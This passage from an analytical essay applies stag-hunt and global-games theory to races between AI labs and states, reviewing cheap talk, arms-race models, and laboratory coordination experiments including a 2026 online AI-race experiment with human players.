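Morris and Shin (2000) point out in *Global Games* that real players can reach the same answer without going through all these steps, by treating the rival as equally likely to be careful or reckless and choosing the better action. With many rivals, they can treat every possible number of careful rivals as equally likely. In the race with five rivals, this puts the switching point at about 5.6.

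The argument works only if both extremes are possible. The RAND model has no upper threshold, so there is no point from which caution can start to spread. Recklessness still spreads upwards until the shared cost reaches 64, above which both outcomes remain possible. In such a race, uncertainty can rule out mutual caution when the damage is moderate but can't guarantee it when the damage is severe.

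Which outcome prevails also depends on whether the players are estimating the same thing. In van Damme and Carlsson's version of the stag hunt, a hunter who sees many hares in the forest infers that the others have seen many too, and may leave the hunt. If hares cross each hunter's path by chance, a hunter who sees one learns nothing about what the others have seen. The hunt can then continue if such encounters are rare enough.

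Labs' estimates of AI risk only partly fit this model. They draw on much of the same evidence, but they can differ by far more than small errors would explain, as when one lab thinks the danger is negligible and another does not.

### When everyone has seen the same news

Public information can bring back both equilibria. Suppose a published report puts the damage ratio at 5, and each player combines that figure with a private estimate of the ratio. The report and the private estimates each have a typical error of 1.

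A player whose combined estimate is 3 now thinks there is a 95 per cent chance, rather than an even chance, that the rival's is higher, because both have read a report with an estimate of 5. If it expects players with estimates above 3 to be careful, it will be careful too, and so will players with lower estimates, almost down to 1.22.

But caution can't spread down from 15 as it did before. A player whose estimate is just below 15 is nearly certain that its rival's is much lower, so knowing that players above 15 would be cautious doesn't reassure it. If everyone expects recklessness, everyone except a player with an extreme estimate will be reckless, so both outcomes are stable again.

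More accurate private information removes this effect. If the typical private error is 0.1 instead of 1, Morris and Shin's formula gives a single switching point, at about 2.3. This is below 2.6 because the report was alarming, so each player expects the other to be slightly more worried than itself. If the report had put the damage ratio at 1.5, the switching point would have been about 2.8.

Morris and Shin's own example is a decision to invest, in which both outcomes are stable when the return is between 0 and 1. There is always a single equilibrium if

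(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π,

where σ is the typical error of the private information and τ is that of the public information. If the public error is 0.1, the private error has to be below about 0.035. Private information therefore has to be much better than public information, not just equally good.

An announcement can change behaviour by more than its evidence justifies, because each player also learns from it what the others have heard. Morris and Shin cite work by the economist Michael Chwe on advertising during the Super Bowl, the most-watched American football match. Each viewer knows that millions of others have seen the same advertisement, and companies pay more per viewer to reach this audience, especially if they sell products that people want partly because others have them.

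Two labs could receive the same evidence of danger through confidential warnings or a joint public one, but each knows that the other has been warned only if the warning is public. That knowledge could move both from recklessness to caution even if neither changes its estimate of the danger by much. But public information doesn't determine which equilibrium the labs end up in. If they already expect each other to race, a precise public estimate can make the reckless outcome more secure by removing uncertainty that would otherwise undermine it. Public news about a rival's plans can also push the labs towards recklessness.

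### How a little fear spreads

Players may agree about the danger and still be unsure about each other. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two leaders who each decide whether to build new weapons, which is the reckless choice. Each leader knows their own cost of building but not the other's, and the two costs are statistically independent.

Suppose two leaders each get 0 if neither builds. If only one builds, that leader gets 1 minus the cost of building, and the other loses 100. Each leader's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. Leaders with costs below 1 build whatever the rival does, but they make up only 2 per cent of the total.

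A leader with a cost of 2 would prefer that nobody built. But there is at least a 2 per cent chance that the rival will build, so building is worth at least 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1, or 2.98. That is more than 2, so this leader builds too, as does every other leader with a cost below 2.98.

This brings the share who build to 6 per cent, which makes building worthwhile for more leaders. The share rises to 14 per cent, then 29, then 60, and then everyone builds. A 2 per cent chance of facing a leader determined to build has made an arms race certain, even though almost all leaders would rather avoid one.

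Baliga and Sjöström show that this happens if enough leaders have low costs, however small the gain from building alone. With a loss of 100, at least 1 per cent of leaders must have costs below 1, at least 10 per cent below 10, and so on up to the highest cost. If everyone except the determined 2 per cent had a cost of at least 20, fear would not lead anyone else to build, because a 2 per cent risk of losing 100 doesn't justify a cost of 20.

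A group of leaders who would never build can also stop the spread. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives a formula for this case. If costs in the example run up to 120 instead of 50, a sixth of leaders would rather be caught without weapons than pay for them. Fewer than 1 per cent are determined to build, and the spread stops when about 5 per cent build.

Caution can collapse in the same way in the worked example if players differ in how much they mind a catastrophe. Suppose each player's damage ratio is private and equally likely to be anything from 1.2 to 2.2. About 2 per cent of players fall below the lower threshold of 1.22 and are reckless whatever others do. The share of reckless players then grows to 6 per cent, 11, 22 and 43, until everyone is reckless.

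If the damage ratio is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, about 10 per cent of players are reckless by nature, but recklessness spreads to only about 12 per cent in total. The number of players who are almost reckless matters more than the number who are already committed to it. One player who is reckless by nature does little harm if all the others greatly fear a catastrophe, but if they prefer caution only narrowly, a rumour that such a player exists may be enough to make them reckless too.

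### Can talking stop the spread?

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, conversation can reduce the probability of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, provided leaders who are determined to build are rare enough. The conversation is *cheap talk*: the messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff or commit anyone to anything.

In 1990 the mathematician Robert Aumann gave a reason to doubt this. A player that gains from its rival's caution, whatever it does itself, will always promise caution. According to *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998), Aumann concluded that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do". The same reasoning applies to the states in Jervis's arms race.

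In Aumann's example, a player who plays safe gets 7 if the rival also plays safe and 8 if the rival cooperates. A player who cooperates gets 9 if the rival does too and nothing otherwise. A player who plans to play safe therefore has a reason to lie, because persuading the rival to cooperate raises the player's own payoff from 7 to 8. But in Skyrms's stag hunt, a hare hunter gains nothing by misleading the others.

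Aumann's objection applies to the worked example. With a prize of 100 and damage of 500, a player that intends to be reckless raises its payoff from −60 to −18 if it can persuade its rival to be careful. It gains at every damage ratio, because a careful rival is easier to beat and less likely to cause a catastrophe.

Baliga and Sjöström answer the objection by pointing out that most leaders want a conversation both to dissuade the rival from building and to reveal whether it will. Leaders who are determined to build care only about dissuading the rival. Those with slightly higher costs care a great deal about learning its plans, because they would like to do whatever it does.

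In their solution, leaders with very low or fairly high costs send a peaceful message, and those in between send an aggressive one. If both messages are aggressive, neither leader builds, since each has shown that it isn't determined to build. If one is aggressive and the other peaceful, both build. If both are peaceful, leaders with fairly high costs hold back, while those with very low costs take advantage of them by building.

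A leader in the middle group could pretend to be peaceful, but would then have to guess whether the rival was sincere. Sending an aggressive message avoids this uncertainty but leads to more arms races. It also helps the peaceful majority, because fear had spread through leaders in the middle group, and an exchange of peaceful messages now shows that neither leader belongs to that group.

With the numbers used above, leaders with costs below about 4.2 send an insincere peaceful message, those with costs between 4.2 and 13 send an aggressive one, and the remaining 74 per cent are sincerely peaceful. Neither side builds in about 58 per cent of encounters, compared with none before. If the gain from building alone is 0.1 instead of 1, so that only 0.2 per cent of leaders are determined to build, that share rises to about 84 per cent.

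Aumann's point still partly holds, because the most dangerous leaders also promise peace and other leaders can't tell that they are insincere. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval agreement that limited Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. Britain thought trusting Hitler was worth the risk, but he signed treaties he didn't intend to respect. In the model, talk works because such leaders are rare, even though it doesn't expose them.

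The solution is also delicate. Leaders must understand that an aggressive message from both sides means peace, and there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. A simpler arrangement, in which leaders with costs below some level sound aggressive and all others sound peaceful, doesn't prevent the arms race. Real diplomats may do better or worse than the theory predicts, and laboratory experiments have tested how well people do.

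Talk can also make matters worse. *The Hobbesian Trap* adds an extremist in one country who wants it to be aggressive and can make a public statement before the leaders act. The extremist knows how hawkish the leader at home is, and speaks out only when that leader is wavering and the statement will lead them to attack. The statement makes the foreign leader more afraid and more likely to attack, which gives the leader at home a reason to attack too.

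Both leaders know what the extremist is trying to do, but neither can safely ignore a provocation, because each expects the other to react. The extremist's silence doesn't reassure them either, because it may mean that the extremist's own leader is already so hawkish that no provocation was necessary. In a technology race, an adviser or investor who publicly insists that a rival will never slow down could have the same effect, even if everyone knows that this person wants a race.

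### Habits and mistakes

Another argument for risk dominance doesn't require players to reason about each other. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, studied populations that play a game repeatedly. Most players choose whatever would have done best against recent behaviour, but now and then one makes a mistake. Occasionally, enough players make the same mistake at once to move the whole population to the other equilibrium.

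Suppose 100 players play the worked example, with damage five times the prize. If they are all reckless, about 23 have to be careful by mistake before caution becomes the better choice. If they are all careful, about 77 have to be reckless by mistake before recklessness becomes the better choice. When mistakes are rare, 23 simultaneous mistakes are far more likely than 77, so in the long run the population is in the careful equilibrium nearly all the time. When the damage is only twice the prize, the corresponding numbers are 65 and 35, and the population is reckless nearly all the time.

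The long run may be very long. If each player makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, the chance that 23 out of 100 do so in the same round is about one in 10²⁴. A race with only a few rivals would need fewer mistakes to switch outcomes, but the rivals can't replay it thousands of times, and a catastrophe would end it. The argument is therefore much more useful for explaining customs that have had centuries to settle than for predicting who will be careful in a race this decade.

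Over shorter periods, the outcome depends on the initial mix of players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* considers a population in which players are either always safe or always unsafe, and the more successful type becomes more common. All-safe and all-unsafe populations are both stable when an unsafe player's risk of losing everything is between about 52 and 92 per cent. At a risk of 60 per cent, the payoffs imply that safe players take over only if they start as more than about 68 per cent of the population. At a risk of 80 per cent, the threshold falls to about 19 per cent.

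Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, uses laboratory experiments to compare theories of gradual adjustment with more traditional ones. The comparison matters for a race that has already begun, because rivals who have learned from experience to expect recklessness could stay reckless for as long as the race lasts, even if risk dominance favours caution.

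### Knowing how capable the rival is

Doubts about a rival's intentions can make recklessness spread, but information about rivals' capabilities can also increase the danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the model from *Racing to the Precipice* to two states and lets luck help decide the winner.

One model of a technology race covers three cases: neither state knows either side's capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. Each case has only one equilibrium in which identical states behave alike, so the model isn't a stag hunt. It shows how information changes the danger when there is no second equilibrium for the states to shift to.

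As in *Racing to the Precipice*, making both states' capabilities public leads them to take more care if the gap in capability turns out to be large, and less if it is small. Which effect is larger depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how reliably a state with a small lead wins.

In the main example, capability ranges from 0 to 1.44 and losing is 90 per cent as bad as a disaster. Letting states know each other's capability, rather than only their own, increases the danger when decisiveness is above 6 and reduces it when decisiveness is below 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. Keeping states ignorant even of their own capability is never more dangerous than letting each know its own, but it would be hard to achieve through policy.

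Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States learned otherwise in 1961, when it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that private information caused a build-up that accurate information might have prevented. The dates only partly support this, because the United States built most of the more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles it had by 1965 after discovering that it was ahead.

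Fudenberg and Koh reach a more favourable conclusion about openness because the firms in their model can respond to what they see. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't use what it learns to punish a reckless rival.

Disclosing a lab's internal progress could have opposite effects, depending on what rivals expect of each other. The disclosure shows both whether the lab is keeping to an agreed pace and how close the race is. Rivals who expect each other to be careful can use this information to catch cheating, while rivals who already expect a race may learn only that going slightly faster would win it.

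## How people play stag hunts in the laboratory

When mutual caution and mutual recklessness are both stable, payoff dominance predicts that players will always be careful. Risk dominance predicts caution only when the critical belief, the trust a careful player needs in its rival, is below 50 per cent. Economists have tested these predictions by having people, usually students, play stag hunts for small sums. The players typically don't know who their partner is, and they choose between options with neutral labels such as "1" and "2". Stag corresponds to being careful in a race and hare to being reckless, although hare is the choice that protects a player from a bad result.

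### How much trust pairs need

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues had pairs play a stag hunt. Each player got 1,000 points if both hunted stag. A player who hunted stag alone got nothing, and a player who hunted hare got 800 whatever the partner did. The critical belief was therefore 80 per cent, meaning that hunting stag had the higher expected score only for a player who believed the partner was more than 80 per cent likely to hunt stag too. When the players couldn't communicate, the great majority chose hare.

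That result suggested that risk dominance decides such games, but later results were more mixed. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data from this experiment and seven later ones, with 970 players in total. By the eighth round, the share choosing stag ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the experiment and the payoffs. Nearly everyone chose stag in the two cases where it was risk-dominant, but some groups also settled entirely on stag when hare was risk-dominant.

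One reason may be that the critical belief doesn't measure how much a player loses by guessing wrong. In 2001 Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck published an experiment that kept the critical belief at 80 per cent and varied this loss. In all three of their games, a stag hunter got 45 if the partner also hunted stag and nothing otherwise. The last column comes from data that Dal Bó and his co-authors pooled, and its first figure includes players from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

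| Hare's payoff if partner hunts stag | Hare's payoff if partner hunts hare | Cost of wrongly choosing hare | Cost of wrongly choosing stag | Chose stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 71% |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 55% |
| 35 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 31% |

Fewer people hunted stag as the penalty for a wrong choice grew, but the hare hunter's payoff also became steadier, varying by 30 points in the first game and by only 5 in the third. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separated the two changes. When the relative riskiness of stag and hare stayed the same, raising the penalty had no effect on how often people chose stag, whereas changing the relative riskiness had a large effect. People may therefore have chosen hare in the third game because it was close to a sure thing.

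Most of the early experiments used games with critical beliefs between 67 and 80 per cent, so they couldn't show much about easier cases. Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a much wider range. In each of fifteen rounds, 70 students at Brown University played sixteen different stag hunts at once, with a new partner every round. Two stag hunters got 90 points each and two hare hunters got 60 each. The other payoffs varied from game to game. Nine of the sixteen games gave these results:

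| Critical belief | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 38% | 73% | 91% |
| 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 44% | 73% | 84% |
| 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 53% | 43% | 19% |
| 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 91% | 40% | 9% |

Cooperation generally fell as the critical belief rose, and experience strengthened this pattern, but there was no sharp switch at 50 per cent. In the game with a critical belief of 43 per cent, more than 90 per cent of one group ended up hunting stag, while in another group the share fell below 20 per cent. The game at 80 per cent also stands out because its payoffs were 90 or 40 for stag and 85 or 60 for hare, so a mistake reduced a player's payoff relatively little, as in the first of the three games from 2001.

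If rivals in the worked example behaved like these students, nearly all would be careful when the damage was five times the prize, which puts the critical belief at 23 per cent. Between a tenth and a fifth would be careful when the damage was only twice the prize, which raises the critical belief to 65 per cent. This is only a rough guide, partly because the students could not lose money.

It is also rough because behaviour depended on the setting. When other students played the game with a critical belief of 62 per cent on its own, instead of alongside fifteen others, many more hunted stag, and the share grew with experience. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that sixteen games were too much to think about, but giving players of the single game five options instead of two didn't reduce cooperation. To check whether players were averse to gambling, they had some students earn points that served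 as their percentage chance of winning $35, which gives even a cautious person a reason to maximise points. By the last round, these students' choices did not differ significantly from the others' in any of the games.

### Why larger groups do worse

The best-known experiment on larger groups is by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, who published it in 1990. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes its design in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose a number from 1 to 7, which can be thought of as a level of effort. Each student then received

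$0.60 + $0.20 × (the lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (the student's own number).

Each student got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10. Nobody gained by going above or below the group's lowest number, so all seven levels were equilibria.

The students' first choices varied widely, but in all seven groups the lowest number chosen was 1 in every round after the third. By the tenth round, 72 per cent of the students were choosing 1. They seem to have understood the game, because when the experimenters stopped charging for effort, 84 per cent chose 7 immediately and 96 per cent did so by the fifth round. When the charge returned, 84 per cent were choosing 1 again within five rounds, although they had just seen nearly everyone choose the highest number.

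Pairs playing for the same payoffs did much better. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, a paper from 2006, collected results from several experiments of this kind. The table shows where groups stood in the fifth round:

| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone at 7 | Somebody at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
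| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

Group size matters here for the same reason as in the hunt that needs all ten hunters. If the others will each choose either 7 or 1, a student does better with 7 than with 1 only if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that all of them will choose 7. With one partner, 50 per cent confidence is enough, but with fourteen others who choose independently, the student must be about 95 per cent confident in each.

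Stable partners matter as well as group size, since pairs did well only when the same two people stayed together. When Van Huyck and his co-authors gave students a new partner every round, their choices drifted without any clear trend. With a fixed partner, a player can choose a high number at a small loss to show what is possible, and then benefit when the partner follows. A few firms that face each other for years are closer to the fixed pairs than to strangers who meet once, provided they can see what the others do.

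It also matters whether one person can spoil the result for everyone. In a later experiment by the same three economists, each member of a nine-person group earned more when the group's median choice was higher, and less when their own choice was further from it. The groups almost always settled at the median of their first round. They did not fall to the lowest choice, because a single low choice hardly affects a median, but they did not rise to the highest either. A race in which one reckless lab can ruin the outcome for everyone resembles the first experiment. If caution is worthwhile once a large enough group has adopted it, the race is more like the second, and early choices could have lasting effects.

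The slide to the worst equilibrium is one of the more dependable results in experimental economics. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, list several replications with groups of 6 to 14 people. But they conclude from the wider evidence that failure to reach the best equilibrium is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. They argue that the early experiments combined several features that discourage cooperation, and that groups did better when they had more rounds, when effort cost less or when the best outcome paid much more than the others.

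Giving people finer choices may also help. When Van Huyck, Battalio and Frederick Rankin offered 101 levels of effort instead of seven, groups' effort tended to rise gradually. That fits the theoretical result that a reckless equilibrium can disappear when teams can be slightly more careful. But the experiment also had twice as many rounds, and Devetag and Ortmann think either change could have contributed.

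Weber found that a large group could also succeed by starting small. Two people played first, and others joined gradually until there were twelve. When newcomers could see the group's past results, several groups of twelve remained above the lowest level, and some stayed at the highest. When newcomers couldn't see those results, every group ended at the lowest level, as did every group that began with twelve. Newcomers therefore needed evidence that the existing members had cooperated, and the existing members needed to know that the newcomers had seen it.

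### What promises achieve

Cooper and colleagues also let players send their partners nonbinding messages about what they intended to do. When only one player in each pair could send a message, more people hunted stag, but many pairs still failed to cooperate. When both could send one, the pairs always ended up hunting stag.

Aumann's objection to cheap talk doesn't apply to this game because a hare hunter gained nothing by misleading the partner, as in Skyrms's stag hunt. The puzzle is why a message from one player wasn't enough. A receiver who believes a promise to hunt stag should hunt stag too, and the sender should then want to keep the promise.

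In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling suggest that some people don't reason that far. A player may instead expect the partner to choose at random, which makes stag worth 500 points on average and hare 800. This player chooses hare and, if asked to send a message, truthfully announces it. If the partner sends the message instead, the player believes it and hunts stag if the partner promises to. One-way communication therefore reassures only the receiver, while two-way communication can reassure both players. In their model, people who think at least one step further hunt stag with either kind of communication.

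A race gives players more reason to lie, because a reckless player benefits when its rival is careful. Experiments with this feature have given mixed results. In some, messages helped only a little, and players who had agreed to hunt stag broke the agreement more often than not. But Ellingsen and Östling cite an experiment by Charness in which messages from one player produced a good deal of cooperation. Timing may matter, since promises seem to work better when senders make them before choosing what to do than after.

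Talking also works less well in larger groups. Weber notes that large groups have trouble reaching the best outcome even when they can communicate. This fits the calculation above, because promises have to convince each member that all the others will keep them.

### Leaving a bad equilibrium

A group that has settled on a bad outcome can escape it only if several people change their expectations at once. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Brandts and Cooper tested whether money could bring this about. Their players acted as employees of a firm whose output depended on the employee who worked least. At first cooperation paid little, and effort usually collapsed. The experimenters then raised the bonus for working hard together.

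In Van Huyck's experiment, raising one's own number by one costs $0.10 and earns $0.20 if everyone else goes at least as high, so it pays on average when the chance of that is above 50 per cent. If the reward were $0.40, any chance above 25 per cent would be enough. A bonus should therefore help, and a larger one should help more, because players need less trust in each other to raise their numbers.

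Brandts and Cooper found that higher bonuses improved cooperation, but large increases worked no better than small ones. Once a group had reached a higher level of cooperation, cutting the bonus made little difference. This suggests that the bonus worked mainly by giving everyone a reason to try again at the same time, when everyone knew the others had the same reason. Afterwards, the group's record of cooperation could keep its members cooperating without the higher bonus.

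Van Huyck's groups behaved very differently when the charge for effort returned. Their size may explain part of the difference, since they had 14 to 16 members and Brandts and Cooper's firms had only four. Another possible reason is that effort was free while the charge was suspended, so choosing 7 then didn't show whether a person would trust the others when effort was costly. People who worked hard for the bonus in Brandts and Cooper's experiment were still taking a risk. For rivals in a race, this second explanation would favour incentives that make caution somewhat more attractive over arrangements that temporarily remove its disadvantages.

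### Private and public information

The theory of global games predicts that private information about the payoffs can leave only one outcome, while precise public information allows two. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared the two cases in the laboratory. Their game imitated a speculative attack on a currency. Joining the attack is like hunting stag, because it pays well if enough other traders join and badly if they don't.

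Whether information was public or private made little difference to what people did. In both cases, groups settled on a cutoff and took the risky action when conditions were favourable enough. Changing the payoffs moved the cutoff in the direction the theory predicts. The cutoff was close to the theoretical one when information was private. People were somewhat more willing to take the risk when information was public, which moved their behaviour towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

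In theory, behaviour should be harder to predict when information is public than when it is private. Heinemann and colleagues found that cutoffs were about equally predictable with public and private information, which is mildly encouraging for joint public warnings about a dangerous technology. But everyone in the experiment received accurate information about the same payoffs, and nobody had a history of mistrust, so it doesn't show how rivals who already expect a race would respond to a public warning.

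### Known and unknown danger thresholds

Some experiments add a catastrophe that strikes the whole group if its members do too little to prevent it. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40 and ten rounds to contribute. If a group raised €120 in total, its members kept whatever money they had left. If it raised less, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing all of it.

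A fair share was €20. At a risk of 90 per cent, people kept €20 if their group succeeded but could expect to keep only €4 if nobody paid. Half of the ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent, people could expect to keep €20 either way, and one group in ten succeeded. At 10 per cent, they could expect to keep €36 if nobody paid, and no group succeeded. Severe danger was therefore necessary for cooperation but far from sufficient, as in the coexistence region of a race.

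These groups knew exactly how much was needed, and a known threshold can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose ten players can each pay 10 for a precaution, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 40. Each loses 10 if they all pay, which prevents the catastrophe, and 40 if nobody pays.

Suppose everyone knows that a catastrophe will happen unless all ten players pay. A player who expects the other nine to pay should pay too, since spending 10 avoids a loss of 40. But if the player expects anyone else to hold back, they should keep the money, because the catastrophe will happen anyway. Everyone paying and nobody paying are both equilibria, so this is a stag hunt.

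Now suppose the number of payers needed is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Each payment lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, whatever the others do. That reduction is worth 4 to the person who pays, but paying costs 10, so nobody pays. Each payment is worth 40 to the group, and all ten players would be better off if everyone paid. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, although the damage and the cost of precautions haven't changed.

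The game remains a stag hunt if players are only slightly uncertain about how many payments are needed to prevent the catastrophe. If the number is eight, nine or ten with equal probability, the tenth payment removes a one-in-three risk, which makes it worth about 13, more than it costs. If the number could be anything from six to ten, the tenth payment is worth only 8, less than it costs. Uncertainty about the size of the damage has no such effect. If the catastrophe might cost each player either 20 or 60 with equal probability, the average is still 40, and with a known threshold the tenth player should still pay.

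The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested these predictions in experiments about climate change. In results published in 2012, groups usually avoided the catastrophe when they knew where the threshold was, even if they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. When the threshold itself was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. In 2014 they reported that behaviour differed sharply above and below a certain level of uncertainty about the threshold. Groups often succeeded when the uncertainty was small and almost always failed when it was large.

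Rivals in an AI race may struggle to coordinate on caution because they don't know exactly how capable a system would have to be to cause a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, both firms can see the level of capability that is safe and can slow down when they reach it. An agreed limit on capability could give real labs a similarly definite threshold, but only if each lab believed that the others would respond if it crossed the limit. Otherwise, the only threshold that matters would still be the unknown level at which a system could cause a catastrophe.

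### From students to states and firms

The stakes in these experiments are small. A student in Van Huyck's experiment could earn between about $6 and $35 in a typical two-hour session. Higher pay may not change much by itself, since *Do we all coordinate in the long run* found that players who chose above their group's lowest effort tended to lower their effort to that level regardless of the stakes or the number of rounds left. But no experiment can put anyone's life or a country's independence at risk, and people might be more careful, or less willing to rely on a rival, when these are at stake.

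A more serious difference is that laboratory players can learn from a bad round and try again, while a technology race may have only one decisive moment. First-round choices may therefore be the better guide to such a race, and they respond less to the payoffs than later choices do. In the experiment at Brown University, 84 per cent of players hunted stag in the first round when the critical belief was 24 per cent, and 40 per cent did when it was 91 per cent. By the last round, those figures were 97 and 9 per cent. Inexperienced rivals might therefore be cautious even when the payoffs make caution a poor choice, or reckless when caution is clearly better.

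Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022), in *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, found that groups whose members felt close to each other did much better in games where payoffs depend on the lowest effort in the group, and confirmed this in a preregistered replication. The main reason seemed to be that members expected more of each other, not that they cared more about each other's earnings. Competing firms and hostile states start with less of this confidence than most groups of friends, and perhaps less than strangers in a laboratory. But they have resources that anonymous students lack, such as lawyers, inspectors and years of contact.

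Experimenters tell the players what every outcome is worth, but rivals in a technology race have to estimate this themselves and may disagree. The experiments therefore show how people behave once they know that mutual caution is stable, but not whether real rivals would agree that it is.

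## Race experiments with people and language models

In most stag-hunt experiments, players can't get ahead of one another. Two studies from 2026 added a race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the first with people, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues then gave the same game to large language models, in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

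Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them to play companies racing each other for technological supremacy. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either a "safe" move, which took them one step forward, or an "unsafe" move, which took them one and a half steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Races lasted nine rounds on average, and players did not know when theirs would end.

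The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But winners, including tied ones, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Losers faced no such risk and kept their smaller earnings. A winner's chance of a setback was the share of their moves that were reckless, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had been reckless half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

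### Two stable outcomes, if players never change course

Suppose each player is either always careful or always reckless, and call the maximum risk r. The expected payoffs combine the prize with nine rounds of smaller payments:

| Own plan | Rival always careful | Rival always reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **Always careful** | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| **Always reckless** | (1−r)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1−r) | (1−r)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1−r) |

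Let r be the maximum risk. Caution is a best response to a careful rival when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − r), which holds if r is at least 51.5 per cent. Recklessness is a best response to a reckless rival when 68(1 − r) ≥ 5.4, which holds if r is at most 92.1 per cent. Mutual caution and mutual recklessness are therefore both equilibria when r is between these two values.

The race is a stag hunt when the maximum risk is 60 or 90 per cent. The critical belief is 68 per cent when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, but only 3 per cent when it is 90 per cent. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, the race is a deadlock, and two reckless players each have an expected payoff of 61.2.

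### What people did

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses: that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would predict how reckless they were. They measured this attitude by asking each person to choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70.

The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, 56 per cent of moves in each group were reckless. The two groups had about 240 members in total, so the experiment would probably have detected a difference of ten percentage points. People who chose riskier gambles were no more reckless in the race.

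One possible explanation for the first result, which Fernández Domingos and Han don't give, is that 60 and 90 per cent both lie in the coexistence region, while 10 per cent lies below it. If both outcomes are stable at 60 and 90 per cent, raising the risk between those levels need not change what people do. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the critical belief falls from 68 to 3 per cent, and much smaller differences in it had large effects on behaviour in the stag hunts at Brown University.

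The experimenters added the 10 per cent group later, after the first results had differed from their model's predictions. In that group, 64 per cent of moves were reckless. The increase is in the expected direction, but it is small for a game in which recklessness is dominant. It is also uncertain, because the differences from the other two groups were statistically significant in simple comparisons but not in regressions that adjusted for characteristics such as age and nationality. The groups differed considerably in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group, 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group.

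Fernández Domingos and Han looked for effects of rivals' behaviour and of falling behind after their registered hypotheses had failed, so these findings are exploratory. The clearest is that people tended to be reckless after their rival had been reckless. For a player who had just been careful and was about level with the rival, the odds of a reckless move were more than 80 per cent higher if the rival had just been reckless.

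The registered regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, estimates the increase at about 33 per cent, which is not quite statistically significant. Part of the link therefore comes from lasting differences between pairs. Such differences would also arise if some pairs had settled on caution and others on recklessness, as in a stag hunt. Winners' and losers' recklessness was more closely related when the maximum risk was higher. This also fits a stag hunt, where matching the rival matters more than in a deadlock, but the evidence is indirect.

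The evidence for the claim in the study's title is weaker. When both players had been careful in the previous round, people who were behind were more reckless than people who were ahead, but this difference is statistically significant only in a regression that also includes each person's first move. After making a reckless move themselves, players who were ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to be reckless again. A regression that leaves out the previous round's combination of moves shows no clear effect of falling behind.

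### The temptation to be reckless once

Real players can change course during the race, which undermines the two simple equilibria. Fernández Domingos and Han consider two more plans, both of which copy the rival's previous move after the first round. "Conditionally Safe" begins carefully, like the retaliators in Skyrms's repeated game, but unlike them it returns to careful play after the rival does. "Conditionally Antisocial Safe" begins recklessly.

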